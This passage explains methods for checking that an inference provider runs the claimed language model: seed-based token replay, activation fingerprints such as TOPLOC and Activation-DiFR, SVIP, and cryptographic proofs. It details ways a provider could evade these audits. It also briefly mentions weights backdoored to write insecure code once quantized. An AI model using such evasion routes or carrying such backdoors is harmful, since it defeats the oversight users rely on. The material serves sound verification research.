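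### From token scores to a verdict

Nearly all tokens from an honest provider score zero, but a few score very high. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B at full precision and replayed its responses, at least 99 per cent of tokens scored zero, while about one in 100,000 scored more than 4. The filters probably cause many of the high scores. A token at the edge of the top-p group may be inside it on one machine and outside it on another, and if the noise strongly favours that token, it can win by a wide margin on the machine that includes it. If the verifier's filters remove the provider's token, the token's score is infinite.

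A few such accidents could dominate an average, so the verifier clips the scores, replacing any above a chosen limit with the limit. Karvonen and colleagues set the limit at a percentile of the honest scores. The 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization. Rare bugs needed a higher limit, because the few large scores are the evidence of the bug. In some of their experiments, a well-chosen limit cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

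The verifier averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and compares the result with a threshold set using trusted runs. Karvonen and colleagues used half of the tokens to set the threshold and the other half to test it. They drew each batch at random from all the responses to a set of prompts. Tokens from the same response share a prompt and a context, so the average score of a batch made up of a few long responses could vary more than their results suggest.

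### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts at a temperature of 1, using up to 512 tokens per answer. The reference deployment ran vLLM in bf16 on one H200 GPU. To learn how much honest deployments vary, they also ran the models on four H200s together, on one A100, on four A100s, and with Transformers instead of vLLM.

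They then changed one thing at a time on a single H200. They compressed the weights to 4 bits, raised the temperature to 1.1 or used the wrong seed. Another variant stored the model's cache (the saved values for earlier tokens that it reuses at each step) in FP8, an 8-bit format. They also simulated a bug that, for 1 per cent of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely tokens.

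The paper reports that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest deployments. This was true of the two smaller models, for which about 99 per cent matched, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B only 97 per cent matched on a single A100 and 95 per cent with Transformers.

Faulty deployments also matched the reference on most tokens. The 4-bit copies agreed with it on 92 or 93 per cent of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise seldom changes the outcome. Few tokens therefore help distinguish a faulty deployment from a correct one, and a short answer may contain almost none of them.

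Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest case. For this model, Karvonen and colleagues give AUC restricted to false-positive rates below 1 per cent, scaled so that guessing still scores 0.5:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
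| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, calculated over all thresholds. At the strict thresholds an auditor would use, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977, and near-perfect detection takes closer to 1,000 tokens. A few ordinary responses provide enough tokens for either. With the two smaller models, the test detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds after 100 to 500 tokens, and the FP8 cache after 1,000 to 5,000.

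The temperature change went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B because the honest baseline mixed A100 and H200 runs. A temperature of 1.1 increases the noise by a tenth, which changes the selected token only when two totals are already close. About 99 per cent of tokens still matched, more than when an honest copy ran on an A100. When the verifier's setup matched the provider's exactly, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

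The mixed baseline also hid the bug that picked from the top two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens by setting all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging. They recommend running several such detectors side by side. A verifier who does so should make each threshold stricter, since every extra test is another chance to flag an honest provider.

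### Choosing the baseline

The Transformers runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged a score of 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 of the 4-bit copy in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of the main baseline because including them made the FP8 cache hard to detect as well. They don't know whether the model's architecture or the software caused the higher score. The exclusion is defensible, but the main results for this model therefore rest on the assumption that the provider uses vLLM.

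They also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The verifier picks one reference deployment, makes the largest change it would tolerate, such as using an FP8 cache, and flags any provider that scores worse than this altered deployment. The verifier then doesn't have to test every GPU and software package that an honest provider might use.

The reference must also run at the precision the provider promised. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* examines an attack in which someone builds weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization, for instance by writing insecure code. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments of three small models as adversarial because it detected the quantization itself. When calibrated against an honest 4-bit copy, the test no longer produced these false positives and still caught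 every malicious version tested.

### The same replay without a seed

A verifier who doesn't know the seed can use the same prefill pass to calculate the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the response, where p is the reference model's probability for each returned token. In the earlier example, A scores 0.67, B 0.77 and C 3.67. A compressed model tends to pick tokens to which the original assigns lower probability, which raises the cross-entropy. Ventor-QTest's centred surprise is the same quantity with its expected value subtracted.

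Karvonen and colleagues used cross-entropy as their baseline, and it needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect deviations such as quantization. Its normal level also depends on the text. For example, a correctly generated list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones.

A cheating provider can also evade the cross-entropy check. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B raised the average from 0.50 to 0.56. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered that copy's temperature to 0.89, its tokens became more predictable and the average dropped to 0.46, which no longer looked suspicious, so detection fell to near chance. The same change slightly raised the Token-DiFR score, making the copy look more suspicious, because the lower temperature was another departure from the agreed settings.

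Cross-entropy did better in some cases. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the mixed baseline, it detected the higher temperature and the top-two bug when the averaged Token-DiFR score did not. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout a response, which increases cross-entropy. Both scores come from the same pass, so a verifier with the seed can calculate both with almost no extra computation.

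### What a known seed adds

A distributional test such as the MMD test checks whether a provider's answers have the right statistics, and many different answers do. When the seed is fixed, usually only one token is valid at each position, or two if they nearly tie. Token-DiFR also needs only one pass per response, so it takes far less computation than the rank-based test. Karvonen and colleagues report that it detected 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens. The rank-based test usually missed such copies, though the two tests were run on different models.

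With a shared random seed, the returned text is evidence that the claimed model generated it, which activation fingerprints don't establish. If another model wrote the answer, its tokens won't match the ones the claimed model picks with that seed. This works only where the claimed model gives several possible next tokens a substantial probability, because when one token is much more likely than the rest, a smaller model would often choose it too.

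A verdict on 5,000 or 10,000 tokens applies to the batch as a whole. If a provider serves a 4-bit copy on a tenth of requests, the average score rises by only a tenth as much, and a simple average could need up to 100 times as many tokens to detect the copy. Scoring each long response separately would help, since 1,000 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. The published experiments didn't include providers that mix models this way.

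Logged seeds let a verifier check any past request using its prompt, settings, seed and returned tokens, which text-only audits can't do. A provider can't prepare by recognising test questions, because the verifier can choose requests from ordinary traffic after the provider has answered them.

### Who chooses the seed

The provider shouldn't choose the seed freely, because it could search for one that fits an answer it has already written. This search is feasible for short answers. A response generated by Llama-3.1-8B under one seed matched the noise from another seed at 76 per cent of positions. If positions were independent, a random seed would fit a whole ten-token answer about 6 per cent of the time, so the provider would need around 16 tries. For 100 tokens, the chance falls to about one in a trillion.

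A provider that can choose the seed freely can also cheat while running the genuine model. It could generate 1,000 answers with different seeds, return the one it prefers, perhaps one that mentions a sponsor, and pass every replay by reporting that answer's seed.

A customer checking its own traffic can prevent both by sending a random seed with each request, and Karvonen and colleagues want providers to offer a setting for this. But if only auditors use the setting, the provider can tell which requests to treat well. To prevent that, the provider would have to attach a seed to every request by default, in a way it couldn't manipulate.

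A regulator who checks the provider's logs can't rely on the customer either, since the customer may be the provider's partner or an invention. In that case the seed should come from something neither side controls. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking models that run across many independent computers, has a similar device. Each computer first publishes a commitment to its internal values, and a hash of all the commitments then becomes a public random number:

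R = Hash(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

VeriLLM uses R to choose which positions to audit, and nobody should be able to predict R when committing. A sampling seed must exist before the response, so the parties would instead commit to the request and some random numbers. They would also need to prevent the last party to publish from trying several values and keeping the one whose hash suits it best.

### Knowing the sampler

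To replay a response from its seed, a verifier must know how the provider turns the seed into noise. vLLM, the engine used in the experiments, gives each request its own random-number generator. SGLang originally used a standard function whose random draws could change with the batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's deterministic mode now generates Gumbel noise with a seeded hash function. The same seed may therefore produce different noise in the two engines.

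The same seed may give different noise in two versions of one engine. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* announces a rewritten core with a new Gumbel-Max sampler that generates its random numbers inside the GPU kernel. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* promises repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

Replaying a response with a different random number generator would make an honest provider look dishonest, because the different noise is equivalent to a wrong seed. A wrong seed gave Qwen3-8B an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. A smaller mismatch in the sampler can look like compression. Changing top-p from 0.95 to 0.85 gave the same model an average score of 0.03.

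Some software, such as the Transformers library, samples without Gumbel noise. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and returns the token whose segment contains it. In the three-token example, A covers 0 to 0.512, B covers 0.512 to 0.975, and C covers the rest. A draw of 0.510 selects A, but a slight numerical difference could move the boundary below 0.510 and select B. Karvonen and colleagues propose a score for this method based on how close the draw was to the returned token's segment.

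Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation for samplers that are too complicated to analyse. The verifier adds small random errors to its logits, runs the provider's sampler with the shared seed about 1,000 times, and counts how often the returned token appears. All of these versions require the provider to disclose its sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this code is usually only a few dozen lines and rarely limits speed, so they would like providers of open-weight models to adopt a common standard.

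### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass. In the original version, the software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, q/p), where q is the large model's probability for it and p is the draft model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose q exceeds p, in proportion to q − p. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from the large model.

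Suppose the large model gives A a probability of 60 per cent and B 40 per cent, while the draft model gives A 80 per cent and B 20 per cent. The draft model proposes A 80 per cent of the time, and the software accepts three-quarters of those proposals, so A appears 60 per cent of the time. The software always accepts B and replaces every rejected A with B, so B appears 20 + 20 = 40 per cent of the time, and the customer gets the large model's distribution.

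Speculative decoding would pass a text-only audit, but ordinary Token-DiFR would flag it. The token no longer has to be the one with the largest sum of logit and noise, so an honest provider could look as if it had used the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was accepted, a replacement or a bonus. The verifier would then run both the main model and the draft model over the text and calculate how likely each token was under that rule and the seed. The verifier would also need the draft model's weights, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method.

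When they ran their experiments, vLLM 0.10 didn't support speculative decoding in its current form. vLLM now does, according to a post on AMD's GPUs (vLLM, 2026). Another post from the same month (vLLM, 2026) presents an adaptive scheme that sets how much of the draft to check at each step, to avoid wasting computing power when the server is busy. A replay might also need a record of those settings, because they affect which random draws produce which token.

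### Audits at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the noise is multiplied by zero, so the verifier only has to check whether the provider returned the token with the highest logit. This requires neither a seed nor the provider's cooperation. Speculative decoding should matter little here too, since it keeps a proposed token only if the large model gives that token the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five Llama providers.

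The free software package *token-difr* can run such audits. According to its PyPI page, it sends prompts to a provider through OpenRouter, converts the answers back into tokens, and asks a second provider, Fireworks by default, for the probability of each token. An audit of 100 prompts, with 200 tokens each, typically costs less than two US cents. The verifier doesn't need a GPU but has to either trust Fireworks or check it against the developer's own endpoint or a locally generated set of answers.

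Match rates are generally above 95 per cent, and the package's documentation lists what can lower them:

| Cause | Typical fall in the match rate |
|---|---|
| Different model | 20 percentage points or more |
| Different system prompt | 5 to 20 |
| Different prompt formatting | 1 to 5 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision | 1 to 3 |
| Converting text back into tokens | 1 to 3 |

The effect in the last row arises because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. It is as large as the effect of 8-bit precision, so the match rate alone can't distinguish the two unless the provider returns the tokens. The documentation sets no pass mark and advises comparing several providers of the same model. That would expose one bad provider among good ones, but not a fault they all share.

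Setting the temperature to zero also removes much of the benefit of sharing a seed. Cross-entropy performs about as well as Token-DiFR at that setting, and neither checks how the provider samples at ordinary temperatures. A provider can see each request's temperature, so it could run the genuine model when the temperature is zero and a cheaper one otherwise.

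## Fingerprints of the model's internal activations

A 4-bit copy of a model usually picks the same token as the original, but its activations differ slightly even when the tokens match. In several schemes, the provider therefore saves an activation fingerprint, a short summary of these values, while generating a response and sends it with the text. The verifier computes its own fingerprint during replay and compares the two. The provider and verifier don't need to share a sampling seed.

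A useful fingerprint has to be small, and it should change only slightly when the activations change slightly. Sending all the activations would take too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 70B's final-layer values for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes. A hash would be tiny, but one rounding difference would change it completely.

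### TOPLOC

TOPLOC, developed at the company Prime Intellect, uses the last hidden layer, whose values the model converts into logits. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values and their positions. Large values are the easiest to reproduce, because small ones often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can leave an exact zero in one run and a small remainder in another.

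A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent, which gives its power of two, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For example, 5 is 1.25 × 2², so its exponent is 2. For 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B, Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of the activations at the 2,048th token of each response between generation and replay. The exponents matched for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest activations and 91.5 per cent of all 4,096. Across all the queries, about 16,000 exponents were off by 100 or more.

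Storing 128 values with their positions would take 768 bytes, at two bytes per value and four per position. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by treating each position and its value as a point and fitting a polynomial through the points. Just as one straight line passes through any two points, one polynomial with 128 coefficients passes through 128 points. The arithmetic uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a chosen number, the modulus, so the encoding adds no rounding errors.

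Suppose the two largest values are 3 at position 4 and 6 at position 9. With a modulus of 7, the positions leave remainders of 4 and 2. (A modulus of 5 wouldn't work, because both positions would leave 4.) The line through the two points is

P(x) = 2 + 2x (mod 7)

since P(4) = 10, which leaves 3, and P(2) = 6. The provider sends the two coefficients and the modulus. The verifier finds its own largest values, at positions 4 and 9 if all is well, and evaluates P there to recover the provider's 3 and 6. If the verifier's list includes a position that the provider's list didn't, P returns an unrelated number, which will usually count as a mismatch.

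At full size, the 128 coefficients take 256 bytes and the modulus takes two more. Ong and colleagues compare these 258 bytes with the 262 kilobytes needed to store the raw values for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1,000 times as much.

The verifier then counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it measures how far apart the mantissas are, in steps of the last binary digit. The response fails if any of three figures is above its limit:

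| Claimed format | Differing exponents | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 8 | 256 | 128 |

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. Each model generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts. They varied the GPU type and the number of GPUs sharing the model, and separately tried three implementations of attention. No honest run exceeded the limits, and they report that TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision they tried.

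Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in these same runs, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show that the limits would work for other GPUs or models, which could produce larger errors.

TOPLOC also had a large practical trial when Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights on practice answers generated by volunteers' untrusted computers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Each computer sent TOPLOC fingerprints with its answers. Making the fingerprints reduced tokens generated per second by only about 1 per cent, because the CPU built them while the GPU continued generating. Validators could check a random sample instead of every answer, because volunteers didn't know which answers would be checked and lost rewards for invalid ones.

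### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose a different summary, Activation-DiFR. Instead of keeping the largest values, the provider multiplies the whole list of activations at a position, a, by a random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than columns:

f = P · a

The rows of P have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The verifier builds the same matrix from a shared seed, which has nothing to do with the sampling seed, and applies it to its own activations. The score is the straight-line distance between the two results:

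d = ‖f − f̂‖

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, up to a fixed scale, if they keep enough dimensions. So if two sets of activations are close, their fingerprints will be close too.

In a small example, P has rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), so it reduces four activations to two numbers. The provider's activations are (3, 1, 2, 0), so f is (3, 2). An honest verifier on another GPU might get (3.1, 1, 2, 0.1), which gives (3.1, 2), a distance of 0.1 from f. If the provider had used a compressed copy of the model, the verifier's activations might be (2.6, 1.4, 2, 0.4), which gives (3.2, 1.4), a distance of 0.63 from f.

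Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on the same models and deviations as their seed-based replay, Token-DiFR. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, at false-positive rates below 1 per cent:

| Tokens with fingerprints | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

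The paper's main claim is that activation fingerprints can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, but AUC averages performance over all thresholds. At strict thresholds, detection takes four tokens, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR. A verifier can therefore judge each response separately, which helps catch a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests.

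This method should not be able to detect a wrong sampling seed, because the activations still fit the text, yet its AUC for that fault was about 0.87 over all thresholds. At strict thresholds it fell to 0.51, close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their honest runs came from several hardware setups and each faulty run from only one, so a classifier can tell the runs apart by their hardware. That probably explains the 0.87, and it may slightly inflate the other figures over all thresholds.

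Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes. Karvonen and colleagues put the saving at 25 to 75 per cent, although their table shows savings of up to 86 per cent when the GPUs differed. They measured the saving only for the FP8 cache, and they counted one byte per stored number, whereas TOPLOC's published encoding uses two.

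### Conflicting results on quantization

In the TOPLOC paper, Ong and colleagues report perfect detection of changes in precision. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's approach, with a single threshold for all models, fails to detect small deviations such as quantization, but they don't give an error rate. Jaghouar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TOPLOC's, state that it reliably detects quantized models, also without giving figures.

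The two papers largely cover different changes. Ong and colleagues set limits for bf16 and fp32, the two formats in their experiments, while Karvonen and colleagues tested 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Computing in bf16 instead of fp32 is easy to detect. The mantissa has 16 more bits in fp32, so rounding a value to bf16 shifts it by up to 32,768 fp32 steps, and TOPLOC allows a mean difference of only 256.

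A 4-bit copy of a bf16 model is harder to detect, because its activations are still in bf16 and differ from the original's only through the coarser weights. The bf16 limits allow a median difference of eight steps, so half the compared values can be off by 3 to 6 per cent or more. They also allow up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ, whereas fewer than one in 128 differed on average in the test on Llama 3.1 8B. The limits are this loose because they have to cover the largest differences between honest runs across several models and setups, including values that fall just inside the top 128 on one machine and just outside it on another.

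TOPLOC's fingerprints contain evidence of quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on TOPLOC's scores for each model, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens. But the classifier had seen examples of the deviation it was looking for, and a verifier in practice may not know which deviation to expect. It is more sensible to set limits for each model, using honest runs and a compressed copy, than to rely on TOPLOC's published limits to catch quantization.

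### SVIP

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR require a verifier who can run the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who can't do this. A platform that connects customers with providers does the computationally intensive preparation once. Each customer then needs only two small neural networks, which together use about 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

The provider runs the claimed model on the prompt and passes the last layer's values through another small network, which compresses them into about four kilobytes. The customer's first network uses the compressed values to answer a question about the prompt, called the proxy task. In the simplest version, the question is which words from a fixed list appear in the prompt. If the list is a, b, c, d, the correct answer for the prompt "abcc" is (1, 1, 1, 0). The platform trains the networks only on the claimed model's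 activations, so their answers should be poor when the activations come from another model.

This simple version is easy to cheat. A provider that knows the correct answer can search for four kilobytes of data that produce it without running any language model, and in tests this worked 99.9 per cent of the time. SVIP therefore makes the correct answer depend on both the prompt and a secret 48-bit string. The customer uses the secret and the second network to calculate the answer. The provider receives only a scrambled version, which it feeds into its compression network. It can then produce the right values from the right activations without knowing what answer the customer expects.

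Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five claimed models, with 13 to 70 billion weights, and six substitutes, with up to 7 billion. On single queries, SVIP rejected an honest provider 3.0 to 4.4 per cent of the time and accepted a substitute at most 2.4 per cent of the time. The paper calls the first the false-negative rate and the second the false-positive rate, the reverse of the usage here. Combining 30 independent queries brings both error rates below one in 100,000. Catching a provider that substitutes on only a tenth of requests would take many more queries, because most of its answers would pass.

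These tests all involved a much smaller model. They don't show whether SVIP can detect a 4-bit copy of the claimed model, whose activations are far closer to the original's.

Each check takes less than 0.01 seconds. The platform has to retrain the proxy task for a model from time to time because secrets become less secure with use, and retraining takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU. A provider that collects enough prompts under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's activations look like the claimed model's, so customers have to change secrets after roughly 400 to 600 prompts. A provider can also pose as a customer, collect pairs of secrets and their scrambled versions, and learn to unscramble others.

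Sun and colleagues recommend retraining after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million queries. An attacker who had collected all of those secrets could recover between 12 and 40 per cent of new ones, depending on the model. They count this as secure because it is below 50 per cent, which is a generous standard. After 100,000 secrets, the rate was at most 6.4 per cent, so a cautious platform could retrain twice as often. Customers would still have to trust the platform to retrain properly, which was one of Ong and colleagues' objections to the design.

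### Fingerprints made from logits

Logits come one step after the last hidden layer and can also serve as fingerprints. Singh and others published one such scheme, LOGIC, in November 2025. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it collects the 20 highest log probabilities at a sample of positions, and the verifier compares them with those from its own replay. Some providers already return that many log probabilities, so LOGIC may need fewer changes to their software than TOPLOC does.

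*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a service that already hides the customer's prompt from the provider. For example, several computers can work on scrambled pieces of the data, so that none of them can read the prompt alone. Because the provider can't read its input, it can't tell which parts of it are a test.

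The customer inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt, along with instructions that keep the prompt and the test tokens from influencing each other. The provider returns logits for every position. The customer compares the test tokens' logits with a public table that a trusted party calculated in advance, so the customer doesn't have to run the model. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing where the three test tokens are.

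Pal and colleagues measured how far the test tokens' logits moved when something changed, adding up the differences over the whole vocabulary:

| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest run with another batch size | 4 | 11 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model in the family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

The figures for honest runs are the largest observed and the others are the smallest, so the suggested threshold of 15 to 20 separates the two groups easily. But the honest runs differed only in batch size. Another type of GPU, or the approximations that private computation can introduce, might require a higher threshold.

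A provider could still save work by skipping some of the tokens. If it skipped a tenth of them at random, it would still process all three test tokens about 73 per cent of the time, and that pass through the model would look correct. The second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 noise patterns to the prompt tokens, and a small network tries to identify the pattern from the final activations at each position. A provider that skipped a token would have a 1 per cent chance of guessing the pattern correctly.

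The network identified the noise correctly about 99 per cent of the time, without making the model's predictions worse. That may not be enough, because the protocol rejects a response if the network is wrong at even one position. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider would fail on 72 per cent of 128-token prompts. Errors may well occur together, which would lower that figure. A customer could also tolerate a few errors, but a provider could then skip a few tokens without being caught. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol sometimes rejects honest providers and accepts dishonest ones.

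On Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt, this version of the protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, a system of zero-knowledge proofs. For 100 tokens, the times were about 38 minutes and 10 hours. The reported speedup of about 15 times comes with weaker guarantees. The protocol depends on SIGMA, a method of private computation that splits the work between two parties, and the protection disappears if the parties collude. Even 22 seconds per token is far too slow for a chat service, so the protocol makes sense mainly for customers who would pay for private computation anyway.

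### Reconstructing a text and generating it

None of the replay-based fingerprints shows which model generated the text. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, then run the claimed model over it in prefill and send the genuine fingerprint from that run.

The same trick limits what TOPLOC's results on altered prompts show. If a provider adds a hidden system prompt and sends the fingerprint from that run, the verifier's replay won't match it. But the provider could generate the answer with the hidden prompt, then run the model again on the customer's original prompt and the finished answer, and send the fingerprint from the second run instead.

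SVIP is even weaker in this respect because its fingerprint covers only the prompt. A provider could run the claimed model on the prompt, which takes relatively little compute, and generate the whole answer with another model.

Providers have a real incentive to cheat this way on long answers, because prefill is several times faster than decode. Suppose generating an answer with the claimed model takes 100 seconds of machine time, a prefill pass over it takes 25, and a small model needs 10 to write it. The cheating provider uses 35 seconds instead of 100 and passes the check. This is similar to speculative decoding without the step in which the large model rejects bad proposals. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such cheating makes little economic sense, since the provider still has to hold the claimed model in memory and do the same amount of arithmetic, but that arithmetic takes less time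 in prefill.

The designs differ in whether they check how the tokens were chosen:

| Design | Who can verify | Check on sampling |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Anyone who can run the model | None in the fingerprint, added in INTELLECT-2 |
| Activation-DiFR | Anyone who can run the model | None, but can be combined with Token-DiFR |
| SVIP | A customer with a small GPU | None |
| LOGIC | Anyone who can run the model | None |
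| Test tokens under private computation | A customer with the public table | The customer picks each token |

INTELLECT-2's validators checked the probability that the claimed model assigned to each returned token. When the model chooses its own tokens, most of these probabilities are close to 1, and lower values are progressively rarer. When a smaller model has written the text, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens the claimed model would hardly ever choose. Because a volunteer could save work by stopping early, the validators also required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker whose probability under the claimed model was above 0.1.

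Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates for these checks. The checks should work best when the substitute is much worse than the claimed model. A 4-bit copy would probably pass, since it mostly chooses the same tokens as the original and would produce few token probabilities near 0.

In the basic form of Pal and colleagues' protocol, the customer receives the logits and draws the next token, so the provider cannot influence the choice. This requires an exchange for every token. If the provider does the sampling instead, the customer can check greedy answers afterwards, but checking random sampling would require a zero-knowledge proof of the sampling step. Pal and colleagues point out that cheating on sampling would save the provider almost nothing, but a provider might have other reasons to steer an answer.

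For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend running Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR together to check both the model's computation and the choice of tokens. Running both requires the provider to save fingerprints and to let someone else choose the seed.

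## Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation

Activation fingerprints require a verifier who can run the model or a third party who has prepared the check in advance, but a customer can check a cryptographic proof without either. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later sends a response with a proof that those weights produce it from the prompt. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without the weights. A false claim could still pass by luck, but designers keep the probability of this, called the soundness error, far below one in a trillion.

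Producing a proof takes far more work than checking one. The two best-documented systems as of November 2026 take 41 to 94 times as long to prove the model's computation on a text as to run it, by their developers' estimates. The proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole numbers and doesn't always produce the same words as the original.

### Checking a product without repeating it

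Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and reports the product C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but there is a cheaper check. It picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r:

Br = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (63, 143)

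Cr = (63, 143)

The two results agree, as they must if C is correct. This test, called Freivalds' algorithm, multiplies a matrix by a vector three times and never multiplies two matrices. For n × n matrices, it takes 3n² multiplications of single numbers, compared with n³ for the full product. For 2 × 2 matrices, the check takes more multiplications than the full product, 12 compared with 8. For 5,120 × 5,120 matrices, 5,120 being the width of Qwen2.5-32B, it takes 79 million instead of 134 billion.

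A provider that knew r in advance could cheat. With r = (1, 2), a false top row of (21, 21) also gives 63, but with r = (1, 3), the true row gives 85 and the false one gives 84. The verifier must therefore choose r at random after the provider has fixed C. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

This test isn't enough to check a whole model, because the verifier has to read both matrices, one of which holds the weights, and a model runs hundreds of matrix products with other operations in between. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three tools that are common in proofs of neural networks and address these problems: commitments, sumcheck and lookups.

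### Committing to weights that can be opened in pieces

A plain hash of the weights commits the provider to them, but a verifier would need the whole weight file to check anything against the hash. Proof systems instead use commitments that the provider can open in small parts.

In hash-based systems, the provider first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which produces a longer list of values. For example, the weights 3 and 2 define the line 3 + 2x, whose values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the provider later claims that the second weight was 1, the values become 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three of the four change. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either weight always alters at least three values. Real systems use polynomials with millions of coefficients, but changing one weight still alters a large share of the list, so random spot checks will find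 the change.

The provider then hashes each value in the list, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, is the commitment. To reveal one value, the provider sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level below the root, which means 22 hashes for a list of four million entries. The verifier recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root.

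### A whole-number version of the model

Proofs establish exact relations between whole numbers. Floating-point inference is poorly suited to this because its results depend on the order of additions. Designers therefore replace the model with an integer surrogate, a whole-number version in which every step has one correct result.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such a surrogate for Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models. It stores most weights and the inputs to most matrix products as whole numbers between −127 and 127. Each row or column has a power-of-two scale, which the software applies only after adding up the products, so the sums are exact regardless of the order of addition.

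Rounding needs a precise rule too. To round 13/4, the provider supplies an integer answer c, and the proof must show that 13 + 2 − 4c lies between 0 and 3. Only c = 3 satisfies this, so the provider cannot choose how to round.

The proof keeps only the remainder of each number after division by a prime. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, small enough for fast arithmetic on a GPU. However, a provider could exploit the remainders to cheat. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 leaves 1, so a provider could claim that 3 + 5 = 1 and still satisfy the equation. Solberg's design therefore attaches bounds to every relation. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 540 million, so it can't reach the prime.

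### Sumcheck for matrix products

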